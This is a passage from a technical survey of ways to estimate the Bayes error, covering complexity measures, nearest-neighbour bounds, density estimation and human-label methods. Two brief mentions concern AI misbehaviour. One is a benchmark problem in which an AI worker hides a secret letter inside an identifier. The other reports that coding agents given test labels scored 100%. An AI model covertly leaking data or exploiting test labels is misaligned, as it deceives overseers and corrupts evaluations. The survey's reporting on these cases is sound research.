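The columns add up to 1.2 and 1.8, so N2 is 1.2/(1.2 + 1.8) = 0.4. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) instead defines N2 as the ratio W/B, which is 0.67 here, so a threshold for one version is wrong for the other.

Thresholds for calling a dataset overlapped are questionable. Gupta and Gupta (2018), in *Handling class overlapping to detect noisy instances in classification*, call a dataset overlapped if N1 is above 0.26, N2 is above 0.6 and F2 is below 0.57. They classified 259 of 438 datasets as highly overlapped. But F2 rises with overlap, so requiring a low F2 excludes the datasets whose feature ranges overlap most.

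As the sample grows, N3 approaches the nearest-neighbour rule's error with unlimited data, which gives upper and lower bounds on the Bayes error. The number of links between classes in the minimum spanning tree also leads to bounds on the Bayes error, but N1 counts the points on those links rather than the links themselves. If coin tosses decide the labels of points on a line, about half of the links join different classes, but N1 is about 0.75 because it counts every point unless both of its neighbours share its label.

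Lorena and colleagues note that N1 can also be high when two classes don't overlap but the gap between them is narrower than the usual distance between points of the same class.

### N2 and cover complexity

Cover complexity is N/(B − W), where N is the mean distance to the nearest training point of any class. N2 uses the same kinds of distance, with four differences:

- **The points.** Cover complexity measures from test points to training points. N2 measures from each point to the rest of the same dataset.
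- **The other classes.** With more than two classes, cover complexity averages the distances to all of them, while N2 takes only the closest.
- **The numerator.** N2 has W where cover complexity has N, which is never larger.
- **The comparison.** N2 divides by the sum of W and B and always lies between 0 and 1. Cover complexity divides by their difference and has no upper limit.

If two equally common classes have the same distribution, N2 is about 0.5 and cover complexity is undefined or extremely large. For the eight points, N is 0.1125, W is 0.15 and B is 0.225, so a leave-one-out version of cover complexity is 1.5.

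The large-sample limits derived earlier for one-dimensional data also apply to N2. With two equally common classes and n points, W is 1/n and B is A/n, where A is the average of the density ratios. N2 therefore approaches 1/(1 + A), and cover complexity approaches 1/(2(A − 1)). Both fall as A rises, so they rank such problems in the same order.

N2 is also related to N3 through the local errors of the nearest-neighbour rule. With unlimited data, the rule errs with probability 2m(1 − m) at an input where the smaller posterior is m. N3 approaches the ordinary average of these local errors. If the combined density of the two classes is the same everywhere, N2 approaches their harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. Inputs where one class is rare strongly lower the harmonic mean.

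The next table gives the limits for four pairs of classes from the earlier discussion of cover complexity.

| Densities of class 1 (class 2 is the mirror image, or the reverse where they differ) | Bayes error | N3 | N2 | Cover complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.6 on the two halves | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.31 |
| 1 on the left half, then 1.8 and 0.2 on the last two quarters | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
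| 1.686 and 0.314 on the two halves | 0.157 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 1.4 and 0.6, plus nine uninformative coordinates | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 27.3 |

N2 shares the weakness found earlier in cover complexity. Its value is the same in the second and third rows, although the Bayes error is almost twice as high in the second. Uninformative coordinates also raise N2 but leave the limit of N3 at 0.42, although they can raise N3 in a finite sample.

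### Counting balls, and unequal class sizes

T1 measures how many balls are needed to cover the data when each ball may contain only one class. Each point gets a ball that grows until it reaches a point of another class, and any ball that lies inside a larger one is removed. T1 is the number of remaining balls divided by the number of points. For the eight points, the ball around 0.05 contains the balls around 0.20 and 0.30, while the point at 0.55 keeps its own. Class 2 is the mirror image, so four balls remain and T1 is 4/8 = 0.5.

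With two or more features, one ball almost never lies wholly inside another. The smaller ball touches a point of the other class, and a larger ball containing it would have to touch that point without extending past it, which is possible only if both centres and the point lie on one straight line. Taken literally, the rule therefore gives a T1 of 1 for almost any dataset with continuous features. Lorena and colleagues describe the original idea in terms of the sets of points inside the balls, and one such set can easily contain another.

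*Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (Pascual-Triana, Charte and colleagues, 2020) proposes the overlap number of balls (ONB), which avoids this problem. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the single-class ball that contains the most points not yet covered, until it has covered the whole class. The algorithm may not use the smallest possible number of balls, which is computationally hard to find, and it needs the distances between all pairs of points.

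ONB has two versions. The total version divides the number of balls by the number of points, and the average version computes this ratio for each class and averages the results. Suppose 900 points of a common class need 9 balls and 100 points of a rare class need 50. The total version gives 59/1000 = 0.059, which hides the rare class's difficulty. The average version gives (0.01 + 0.5)/2 = 0.255.

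Unequal class sizes can lower the Bayes error while making the rare class harder to recognise. In the two-interval example with priors 0.9 and 0.1, the Bayes error is 0.033, but the Bayes classifier misclassifies the third of class 2 that lies in the overlap. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes, is 1/6, the same as with equal priors. The average version of ONB also gives the classes equal weight, so it resembles the balanced error rate more than the Bayes error.

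Pascual-Triana and colleagues tested the measures on 23 real datasets and on 72 balanced and 585 unbalanced artificial datasets made of overlapping circles, rectangles and triangles. In the unbalanced ones, the larger classes had up to 15 times as many points as the smallest, or more where the ratios were compounded. The table lists the sizes of the correlations with the nearest-neighbour rule's performance and with the designed overlap, measured as a share of area. The geometric mean multiplies the classes' accuracies and takes a root, so it is low if the accuracy for even one class is low.

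| Datasets | Correlation with | N1 | N3 | ONB, average version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, balanced | geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Artificial, unbalanced | geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Real | geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Real | AUC | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Artificial, balanced | designed overlap | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Artificial, unbalanced | designed overlap | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

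ONB predicts performance best when the performance measure weights every class equally, but N1 and N3 follow the designed overlap more closely. The designed overlap differs from the Bayes error. Two classes that coincide completely have 100% overlap whatever their sizes, but their Bayes error is 0.5 if they are equally common and 0.0625 if one is 15 times as common as the other.

### Label mixing among several neighbours

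N3 uses one neighbour per point, while two recent measures use many. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, propose a "classificability limit", meant as the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on a problem. They present it as a form of entropy, but their formula simplifies. For a point whose neighbours belong to class c with share p_c, the entropy term is

−Σ p_c log(p_c / ρ_c), with ρ_c = p_c × exp(1 − max p)

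Each logarithm equals −(1 − max p), and the shares add up to 1, so the whole term is 1 − max p. The limit is therefore the largest class share among a point's neighbours, averaged over all points. One minus this limit is the Bayes error formula with neighbour shares in place of the posteriors.

Franco and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true limit as the dataset grows, provided that the neighbourhoods shrink and the number of points in each one grows. For a fixed dataset with continuous features, they show that the estimate tends to 1 as the radius shrinks and to the share of the most common class as the radius grows. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on the chosen radius.

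Small neighbourhoods make the estimated limit too high, because the largest class share in a small sample tends to exceed the largest class probability. If a coin toss decides which of two classes each point is labelled with, the true limit is 0.5, but the expected estimate is 0.75 with 3 neighbours, 0.60 with 16 and 0.57 with 32. Large neighbourhoods can make the estimate too low when they reach across a class boundary.

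On three artificial two-dimensional problems, with 500 training points, 500 test points and 16 neighbours, the estimates followed the accuracy of four kinds of classifier as noise increased. On larger problems with 25,000 examples, the estimates matched the accuracy of neural networks well for 4 and 8 classes, but the match got worse with more classes, up to 64.

The estimated accuracy limit is unreliable on real data. In the Car Evaluation dataset, six categorical attributes determine the label exactly, so the Bayes error is zero, but the estimated limit was well below the accuracy of the trained models. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and the grid of possible inputs, which forces neighbourhoods to include points with other labels. They also advise choosing the distance function that gives the highest limit, but this can favour a function that overestimates the limit.

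Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure label mixing at several scales. Let C_k be the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours that have a different label, so that C₁ is N3. Their measure is

C = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K) / (K q)

where K is √(n − 1) rounded down and q is the probability that two random points of the dataset have different labels. Dividing by q makes the expected value 1 for random labels. For the eight points, K is 2, C₁ is 0.25, C₂ is 0.375 and q is 4/7, so C is 0.55. Close neighbours count most. With 512 points, the nearest neighbour has 17% of the weight and the 22nd has 0.2%.

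With unlimited data, a point's neighbours are practically at the same place as the point, so every C_k approaches the same limit as N3, and C approaches that limit divided by q. Because of this division, C alone does not determine the Bayes error. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, C averages 1 whatever the class sizes, but the Bayes error is 0.5 for equal classes and 0.1 for a 90–10 split.

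Bae and Jeong used C to study the loss surface, which is a network's training loss as a function of its weights. They scattered 512 points over a square and arranged equal numbers of two labels to give 18 degrees of mixing, with 60 datasets for each. On every dataset they trained ten small networks until the networks made no training errors. They estimated how much of the surrounding weight space had a low loss at various distances from each trained network.

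When labels were more mixed, the low-loss region shrank faster close to the trained network. Farther out, it shrank at a similar rate for all datasets. At a root-mean-square weight change of 1, the low-loss networks were right on 59.8% of training points for the most mixed labels and about 93% for the least mixed. Flipping labels on small MNIST images also made the region shrink faster. Among twelve pairs of digits, C ranged from about 0.013 (0 against 1) to 0.277 (4 against 9). Accuracy at the same distance was 97.9% for 0 against 1 and 89.3% for 4 against 9.

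These experiments link label mixing to how networks fit a given training set, but they are not evidence about the Bayes error. In the artificial data, the rearrangement assigns labels only to the 512 sampled points, so new inputs have no label distribution.

### Ranking problems by difficulty

Ho tested the original measures on 844 two-class problems from 14 public datasets and on 100 artificial problems with random labels. A flat boundary could separate the classes perfectly in 452 of the 844. A good measure should put these 452 problems at one end of its scale and the random-label problems at the other. Several measures, including F1, F2 and F3, did this fairly well, but none completely separated the easy problems, the harder real problems and the random-label problems. N1 and N3 were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.96, while T1 and N3 had a correlation of only 0.38.

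The measures varied substantially across the artificial problems, which had between 1 and 100 features. Ho attributes this variation to sampling density, since each problem had 2,000 points regardless of the number of features. If the labels are coin tosses, the Bayes error is 0.5 in all 100 problems.

Random labels can also have a Bayes error of zero. Ho describes them as a very complicated boundary, where each point has one definite label but the labels follow no pattern. The same dataset could come from coin tosses or from such a boundary, and no measure computed from the dataset alone can distinguish the two cases. Any conclusion about the Bayes error therefore needs an assumption, for example that posteriors change little between neighbouring points.

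*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) compares several measures of class overlap on problems with a known Bayes error. It studies small neural networks whose weights were written directly by a language model.

| Problem | Bayes error | Training error of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with a gap | 0% | 0% |
| Two overlapping Gaussians | 10% | 9% |
| Four clusters, with diagonally opposite ones in the same class | 1.2% | 20% |
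| A core surrounded by a shell | 1.0% | 36.7% |
| Two spiral arms | 0.03% | 37.5% |

The linear classifier's error was highest for the spirals, whose Bayes error is almost zero. For the four clusters, N3 was below 1%, much closer to the Bayes error of 1.2% than the linear classifier's error was. But the linear classifier's error better predicted whether a hidden layer would help. Adding one raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on the four clusters and 37.5 on the core and shell. An index that averaged the linear classifier's error with N1 and N3 ranked the four clusters as the easiest problem after the two separated groups, so it did not reflect the benefit of the hidden layer.

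Measures of a dataset's difficulty can help in choosing a classifier even if they have no link to the Bayes error. Nabizadeh Shahre Babak, Koohestani and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets*, trained regression models to predict the accuracy of different classifiers from descriptions of a dataset's complexity. Across 56 image datasets, they report an average accuracy above 86% in predicting how the classifiers rank.

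## Estimating the Bayes error from labelled examples

One label per input does not determine the posterior, because an input can be labelled class 1 whenever that class has a posterior above zero. Estimators of the Bayes error therefore also use the labels of nearby inputs and assume that posteriors change little over short distances. Renggli and colleagues sort these estimators into those that use the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, those that estimate a divergence between the classes, and those that estimate the class densities.

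### The Cover–Hart inequality

With unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour rule has error 2m(1 − m) at an input where the smaller of the two class posteriors is m. The average of this error over all inputs is R₁, and the average of m is the Bayes error, R*.

Since m is at most 1/2, 2m(1 − m) is never below m, so R₁ is at least R*. For the other direction, R₁ equals 2R* minus twice the average of m². An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so R₁ is at most 2R* − 2R*². Together these steps give the inequality that Cover and Hart published in 1967:

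R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The right-hand side rises with R* up to R* = 1/2, so it can be solved for the Bayes error:

½(1 − √(1 − 2R₁)) ≤ R* ≤ R₁

For example, if the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 0.20, the square root is 0.775 and the Bayes error lies between 0.113 and 0.20. The table applies the bounds to four earlier examples.

| Example | 1-NN error with unlimited data | Lower bound | Bayes error |
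|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals, equal priors | 0.167 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Two intervals, priors 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gaussians, Δ = 2 | 0.225 | 0.129 | 0.159 |
| Posteriors 0.9 and 0.1 at every input | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The Bayes error equals the 1-NN error when every input has either a certain label or an exact tie between classes, as in the first row, and equals the lower bound when all inputs are equally ambiguous, as in the last row. Improving either bound requires knowing more about the posteriors than R₁.

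For C classes, the lower bound becomes

R* ≥ R₁ / (1 + √(1 − C R₁/(C − 1)))

which is 0.106 for ten classes and a 1-NN error of 0.20.

Impurity is the error of this same rule, so it gives upper and lower bounds on the Bayes error as the labelled points become dense, which the covering measures of cover complexity and purity do not.

Using more neighbours narrows the range. For two classes, Luc Devroye showed in 1981 that the limiting error with k neighbours is at most 1 + √(2/k) times the Bayes error, so with 200 neighbours it is within 10% of the Bayes error. For the Gaussians at Δ = 2, the limiting error falls from 0.225 with one neighbour to 0.175 with 7 and 0.161 with 63. Renggli and colleagues use a single neighbour because they knew of no such bound for larger k with more than two classes.

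### The Henze–Penrose divergence and spanning trees

The Henze–Penrose divergence leads to the same bounds from a different starting point. For two classes it is

D = 1/(4π₁π₂) × [u − (π₁ − π₂)²], with u = ∫ (π₁p₁ − π₂p₂)² / (π₁p₁ + π₂p₂) dx

It is 0 when the densities are identical and 1 when no input is possible under both. The integral u is the squared difference between the two posteriors, averaged over inputs. The difference at one input is 1 − 2m, and 2m(1 − m) equals ½(1 − (1 − 2m)²), so R₁ = ½(1 − u). The bounds that Berisha and colleagues proved,

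½(1 − √u) ≤ R* ≤ ½(1 − u)

are therefore the Cover–Hart bounds in another notation. For the Gaussians at Δ = 2 their range is narrower than that of the Bhattacharyya bounds (0.102 to 0.303).

The divergence is useful because it can be estimated from a minimum spanning tree, without estimating any densities. The tree connects all the points. The number of links between different classes, divided by the number of points, approaches R₁ as the sample grows, because linked points are then close together and their labels are nearly independent draws from the same posteriors. In the earlier example of eight points on a line, three links join different classes, so the estimate of R₁ is 3/8 = 0.375 and the bounds on the Bayes error are 0.25 and 0.375. The Bayes error of the distribution is 0.167, so with eight points even the lower bound is too high.

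With many classes, the original method builds a separate tree for every pair of classes and adds up the bounds, which can give an upper bound above 1. Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero (2018), in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error*, prove that a single tree over all points gives tighter bounds, which are the Cover–Hart bounds for C classes. They apply the method to MNIST digits reduced to a few numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.

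| Components kept | Lower bound | Upper bound | Test error with 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.247 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| 8 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.107 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.026 |

The bounds fall as more components restore lost information. But the best classifiers on the full images have an error of 0.16%, far below the 2% lower bound in the last row. The difference must come from information that the 32 components lack, the limited sample, or both.

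*Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* shows that the variance of the tree estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of points. *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) tested estimated bounds on two Gaussian classes with five features. The lower bounds based on this divergence were close to the Bayes error with samples of 5,000, but with samples of 50 they varied much more and often exceeded it.

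### Density estimation

A more direct approach estimates each class density and puts the results into the formula for the Bayes error. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a bump at each example. The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, because bumps that are too narrow leave each example as an isolated peak and bumps that are too wide blur the classes together.

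In many dimensions the method tends to give an estimate near zero, because each point adds to the estimated density of its own class. If a class has ten independent Gaussian features with variance 1, two random points of the class are about 4.5 apart. With a bandwidth of 0.5, even the nearest of 500 other points usually adds less than a thousandth as much to the estimated density at a point as the point itself does. Nearly every point then has a much higher estimated density under its own class than under the other, whatever the true overlap.

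Wheat and colleagues measured how the error of the estimate grows with the number of features, using a two-class problem with 2,500 samples per class and the best of five bandwidths. The root-mean-square error was 1.6 percentage points with two features, 7.9 with four and 27 with six. The true Bayes errors were spread evenly from 1% to 49%, so always estimating zero would give a root-mean-square error of about 29 points.

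They also designed an estimator that leaves each point out of the density estimate at that point. It averages the density of each class at the points of the other class, divides by the average density of each class at its own points, and halves the ratio. This fixed the collapse in many dimensions, but the estimator's error did not shrink with more data, and with two features it grew from 4.6 to 5.7 points as the sample rose from 500 to 2,500 per class.

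A short calculation shows why. With unlimited data and accurate densities, the estimator approaches

∫ p₁p₂ dx / (∫ p₁² dx + ∫ p₂² dx)

which is not the Bayes error. For two Gaussian classes it equals ½ exp(−Δ²/4), or 0.389 at Δ = 1 and 0.009 at Δ = 4, where the Bayes errors are 0.309 and 0.023.

### Bias from distant neighbours

The nearest-neighbour bounds hold for unlimited data. In a finite sample, the neighbour lies some distance from the new input and has different posteriors. If class 1 has a posterior of 0.1 at the new input and 0.3 at its neighbour, the two labels differ with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34, compared with 0.18 if both posteriors were 0.1.

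The measured 1-NN error is therefore usually above R₁, so the lower bound calculated from it is usually too high. In the earlier example of a thousand alternating stripes, which is an extreme case, the formula gives a "lower bound" not far below 0.5 with 50 training points, although the Bayes error is zero. Even when the two bounds are close together, the Bayes error may lie outside them, because both can be wrong in the same direction.

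For smooth densities, the bias shrinks like n^(−2/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. The distance from an input to its nearest neighbour shrinks like n^(−1/d). Because neighbours lie on all sides of the input, errors proportional to this distance largely cancel, and the remaining error grows with the square of the distance. Halving the bias takes twice as much data with two features, 32 times as much with ten, and about 34 million times as much with fifty.

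Donald Hummels studied this bias in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric estimation of the Bayes error*, supervised by Keinosuke Fukunaga. He concluded that using a larger sample is often not a practical way to improve nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers. He recommended adjusting the decision threshold, the number of neighbours, the distance function and the shape of the kernel instead, and gave techniques for reducing the bias or compensating for it.

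### Extrapolating over sample size

If the form of the bias is known, measurements at several sample sizes can reveal the limit. Snapp and Xu (1995), in *Estimating the Bayes Risk from Sample Data*, use the expansion

error with n points = R_k + c₂n^(−2/d) + c₃n^(−3/d) + …

where R_k is the error of the k-neighbour rule with unlimited data. They draw many training sets of different sizes, measure the average error at each size, and choose R_k and the coefficients to fit these averages. The Cover–Hart or Devroye inequality then converts R_k into a range for the Bayes error.

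Tests of the method used the two Gaussian classes at Δ = 2, whose Bayes error is 0.159, with either a single feature or that feature plus four uninformative ones. Sample sizes ran from 10 to 3,000.

| Neighbours k | True R_k | Estimated R_k, 1 feature | Estimated R_k, 5 features | Range for the Bayes error, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2248 | 0.2287 | 0.2287 | 0.172 ± 0.057 |
| 7 | 0.1746 | 0.1744 | 0.1700 | 0.148 ± 0.022 |
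| 63 | 0.1606 | 0.1606 | 0.1595 | 0.156 ± 0.004 |

All three ranges contain the true value. The last one looks so precise because the ranges account only for the inequality and leave out the uncertainty of the fit.

Snapp and Xu also applied the method to pixels of a satellite image, with five colour bands as features and a threshold on another band as the label. Fitting expansions up to the second, fourth and sixth power gave 1-NN limits of 0.0757, 0.0758 and 0.0766. They estimated the Bayes error as 0.057 ± 0.019. The true value for these pixels is unknown, so agreement between the fits shows only that the result is stable.

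The expansion assumes that the class densities have several bounded derivatives, so it does not apply to the two-interval example, where the densities jump at 0.4 and 0.6. Renggli and colleagues add that the number of samples needed for an accurate fit grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules the method out for most modern data.

The system built by Renggli and colleagues uses a simpler curve, in which the logarithm of the error falls in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of examples, n. This curve approaches zero as n grows, even if the Bayes error is high, so they use it only to predict the effect of a modest amount of extra data. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 40% random label noise, it predicted that fewer than 10,000 extra images would bring the estimate down to 0.5, which is plausible. It predicted that reaching the noise level itself would require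 millions of extra images, which they take as a sign that the target is out of reach.

### A simulation study with known Bayes errors

Wheat and colleagues compared the main methods on artificial problems, with more than 2,500 simulations for each combination of problem, sample size and number of features. There were four problems, each with two equally common classes:

- one Gaussian cluster against another
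- three clusters against two clusters placed between them
- three clusters against a spherical shell
- a central cluster with an outer shell against a shell in between

They found each true Bayes error by applying the Bayes classifier to about a million points. They counted an estimator as usable if the middle 95% of its errors spanned less than 5 percentage points.

For the nearest-neighbour method, they tried every odd k from 1 to 199, classified each point using all the others, and kept the lowest error. They used this error, the lower bound calculated from it, and the midpoint between the two as separate estimates. They found that choosing the lowest of 100 errors caused no significant underestimation, since the finite-sample bias raises the estimate.

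The table gives the width of the 95% range for the most accurate estimator, with 2,500 samples per class. It leaves out a classifier that assumes Gaussian features.

| Problem | 2 features | 4 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster against cluster | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Three clusters against two | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Clusters against shell | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Cluster and shell against shell | 2.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 |

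Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate in most settings, though spanning-tree estimates were sometimes better with many features. To stay below 5 points on all four problems, the best estimator needed 1,000 samples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. These numbers come from the hardest problem. On the easiest, 1,000 per class were enough with four features.

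The best version of the nearest-neighbour estimate was the measured error itself with few features, the midpoint with more, and the lower bound with the most, as expected if the bias grows with the number of features. The number of features at which one version overtook another also depended on the problem, which makes it difficult to choose a version in practice. Wheat and colleagues conclude that no estimator met all their requirements.

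Two aspects of the simulations affect how well these results apply to other data. Every feature helped to separate the classes, whereas real data often contain features that add only noise. The Bayes errors also covered nearly the whole range from 1% to 49%, and some estimators were much more accurate when the Bayes error was low. Even the Bayes classifier had a range of 3.6 points when tested on 1,000 samples per class, because a random sample can be easier or harder to classify than the distribution it comes from.

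### Many pretrained representations

Images and text have far more than four features, so estimates from raw inputs are too inaccurate to be useful at realistic sample sizes. Snoopy, the feasibility-study system of Renggli and colleagues, measures the 1-NN error in more than 15 representations, most of them from networks pretrained on other data. It converts each error into the Cover–Hart lower bound and reports the smallest bound. A user enters a target accuracy, and the system labels it realistic if the corresponding error is at least as high as this bound.

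Each estimate has three sources of error. Any information lost in the representation raises the estimate, as does the finite sample, while using the lower Cover–Hart bound lowers it. If the two upward effects together outweigh the downward one in every representation, all the estimates are too high and the smallest is the closest to the Bayes error.

Nobody can check this condition on real data, because none of the three effects can be measured there. It fails for the two intervals with equal priors if data are unlimited, where the estimate is 0.092 and the Bayes error is 0.167. For two classes, the lower bound can be as little as half the Bayes error. The same formula is not valid for other classifiers. For example, if a logistic regression already attained a Bayes error of 0.10, the formula would give an estimate of 0.053.

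Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on three image and three text datasets, with and without added label noise. The true Bayes errors are unknown, so they compared the estimates with the best published error plus the increase that the noise should cause. Snoopy's estimates were usually closer to this value than those from logistic regression on the same representations or from an automated model search. Logistic regression did slightly better on IMDB and SST2, two sets of film reviews. On IMDB, using one language model's features instead of another's doubled the gap between the estimate and the best published error.

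The system is also fast. On CIFAR-100 it took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a single network with one group of settings took almost 10 hours. Correcting a label does not change which points are neighbours, so updating the estimate after a round of corrections takes a fraction of a millisecond. In simulations where users corrected labels until a target became realistic, using the system cost less than retraining an expensive model after each round.

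### Tests against exact probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents text problems whose Bayes errors are known exactly. A program draws hidden factors, a fixed rule turns them into an outcome, and a short memo describes only some of the factors. Adding up the probabilities of all hidden states that fit a memo gives the exact posterior.

In one problem, the reader must decide whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by writing it into a 16-letter identifier, which the worker does half the time. Otherwise the letter at the relevant position is random and matches the secret by accident with probability 1/26. A reader who knows the secret letter needs to err only on accidental matches, so the Bayes error is ½ × 1/26 = 0.019. The other two problems concern whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debt. Hiding more factors raises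 the Bayes error.

| Problem | Most information visible | Less | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Leaked letter | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.145 |
| Credit risk | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.167 |

Dai and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour bounds, with one and five neighbours, on peer review and credit risk. Half of each sample supplied the neighbours and the other half the test points. Even with 4,000 cases, the lower bound often exceeded the true Bayes error, especially when most information was visible. Larger samples reduced the discrepancy only slowly.

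Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of pages, which add to the distances between cases. Removing these details lowered the estimates made with the most information visible, but those estimates were still above the true values. Another cause is that the relevant attributes in peer review have 19,683 combinations, so a case may have no close counterpart among 2,000 others.

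These estimators cannot handle the leaked-letter problem, because identifiers practically never repeat and a standard distance function does not single out the one letter that matters. Dai and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison. But the rule is simple, and in one run a language model that had seen 50 labelled memos wrote a short program that matched the Bayes classifier's answers on all 500 test memos. A distance-based estimate can therefore greatly overstate the Bayes error of a problem that is easy for a learner with the right form of rule.

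### What no estimator can guarantee

In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove that for any estimator of the Bayes error, there are distributions on which it converges arbitrarily slowly. Some estimators approach the Bayes error on every distribution, such as the test error of a nearest-neighbour rule whose number of neighbours grows suitably with the sample size. But no sample size is large enough to guarantee that such an estimate is close on every distribution.

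The earlier contrast between coin-toss labels and fixed labels without a pattern shows why the Bayes error is hard to estimate from labelled examples. Suppose the input is a random whole number from 1 to a trillion. In the first case, every label is a new coin toss, so the Bayes error is 0.5. In the second, each number keeps the result of a single toss, so the Bayes error is 0. A sample of 10,000 examples has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing any number twice. Without a repeat, both cases produce the same kind of data, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 on average in one of them. The same problem occurs with a larger sample if the range of numbers is large enough.

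Without repeated inputs, only a lower limit on the Bayes error needs an assumption about the distribution. Any classifier's error on new examples gives an upper limit, whatever the distribution. For example, if a classifier makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 test examples, the Bayes error is at most about 0.105 with 95% confidence. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a related asymmetry: estimation error has convergence rates that hold for every distribution, but approximation error can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

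The upper limit is valid only if the test examples are new to the classifier. Dai and colleagues gave some program-writing agents the test labels, and these agents often scored 100%, which is above the expected accuracy of any classifier without access to those labels. When scored against the exact posteriors, their average accuracy was below the best achievable.

Convergence rates can be proved if the class densities are assumed to be smooth. *Learning to Benchmark* (Noshad, Xu and Hero, 2019) presents an estimator based on balls of a fixed radius ε around the data points, and proves that it converges to the Bayes error rather than to a bound on it. For n examples with d features, the estimator's bias has one part proportional to ε^γ, because large balls mix inputs with different posteriors, and another proportional to ε^(−d)/n, because small balls contain too few points. Here γ describes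 how smooth the densities are. With the best radius, the estimator's typical error shrinks like n^(−γ/(γ+d)). For γ = 1, halving that error takes four times as much data with one feature and about 2,000 times as much with ten.

The same obstacle arises when the task is to predict a number instead of a class. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) show in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* that no estimate of the lowest possible squared error converges quickly for all distributions. They then study two estimators, assuming that the best prediction changes at a limited rate as the input changes.

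Stronger assumptions help more when they are true. Naive Bayes, a Gaussian classifier left out of the table of simulation results, assumes that the features are independent and Gaussian within each class. This assumption is true for the cluster-against-cluster problem. With 30 features and 2,500 samples per class, the 95% range for naive Bayes was 3.3 points wide, compared with 14.7 for the best method without the assumption. On the problem with three clusters against two, where the assumption is false, naive Bayes was not the best estimator in any setting.

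In the whole-number example, a second label for each input would distinguish the two cases without any such assumption, because the two labels would disagree half the time if they were coin tosses and never if they were fixed.

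## Estimating the Bayes error from repeated human labels

Several labels for the same input give an estimate of its posterior without using neighbouring inputs, so the estimate does not depend on a choice of distance or representation. If 45 of 50 people call a photograph a cat and the other 5 call it a dog, the estimated posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many people label the input and on whether their labels follow the same probabilities as the labels a classifier has to predict.

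### Averaging the smaller probability

For two classes, the Bayes error is the average of the smaller posterior over all inputs. If p_i is the probability of class 1 at input i, a sample of n inputs gives the estimate

(1/n) Σ min(p_i, 1 − p_i)

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed this estimator in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* For example, a doctor might put the probability of a disease at 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 1 and 0.30 for five patients. The probabilities of the less likely diagnosis are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0 and 0.30, and the estimate is their mean, 0.17. The doctor could report only these smaller probabilities, without sharing any patient's data or revealing which diagnosis is more likely.

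If the probabilities are exact, the estimate is correct on average, and with probability at least 1 − δ it lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the Bayes error. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.0068. The bound does not depend on the number of features, whereas neighbour-based estimates get much worse as features are added. Ishida and colleagues tested the estimator on Gaussian classes with up to 20 features and found it fairly accurate even for small samples. A neural network needed many more examples before its test error approached the Bayes error. Using the network's own probabilities in the estimator usually gave too low a value, because networks tend to be overconfident.

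Examples from one class are enough to estimate the Bayes error if the class's prior π is known. Let r be the probability of that class given the features of one of its examples. The Bayes error is then π(1 − E[max(0, 2 − 1/r)]), where the expectation is over examples from that class. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals with equal priors, r is 1 for two-thirds of class 1 and 1/2 for the rest, so the Bayes error is ½(1 − 2/3) = 1/6, as before.

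*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* extends the method to the balanced error rate, whose lowest achievable value is the average of ½ min(p/π, (1 − p)/(1 − π)). With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 on the same intervals, this term is ½ in the overlap and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 1/6, as found earlier.

### Too few votes

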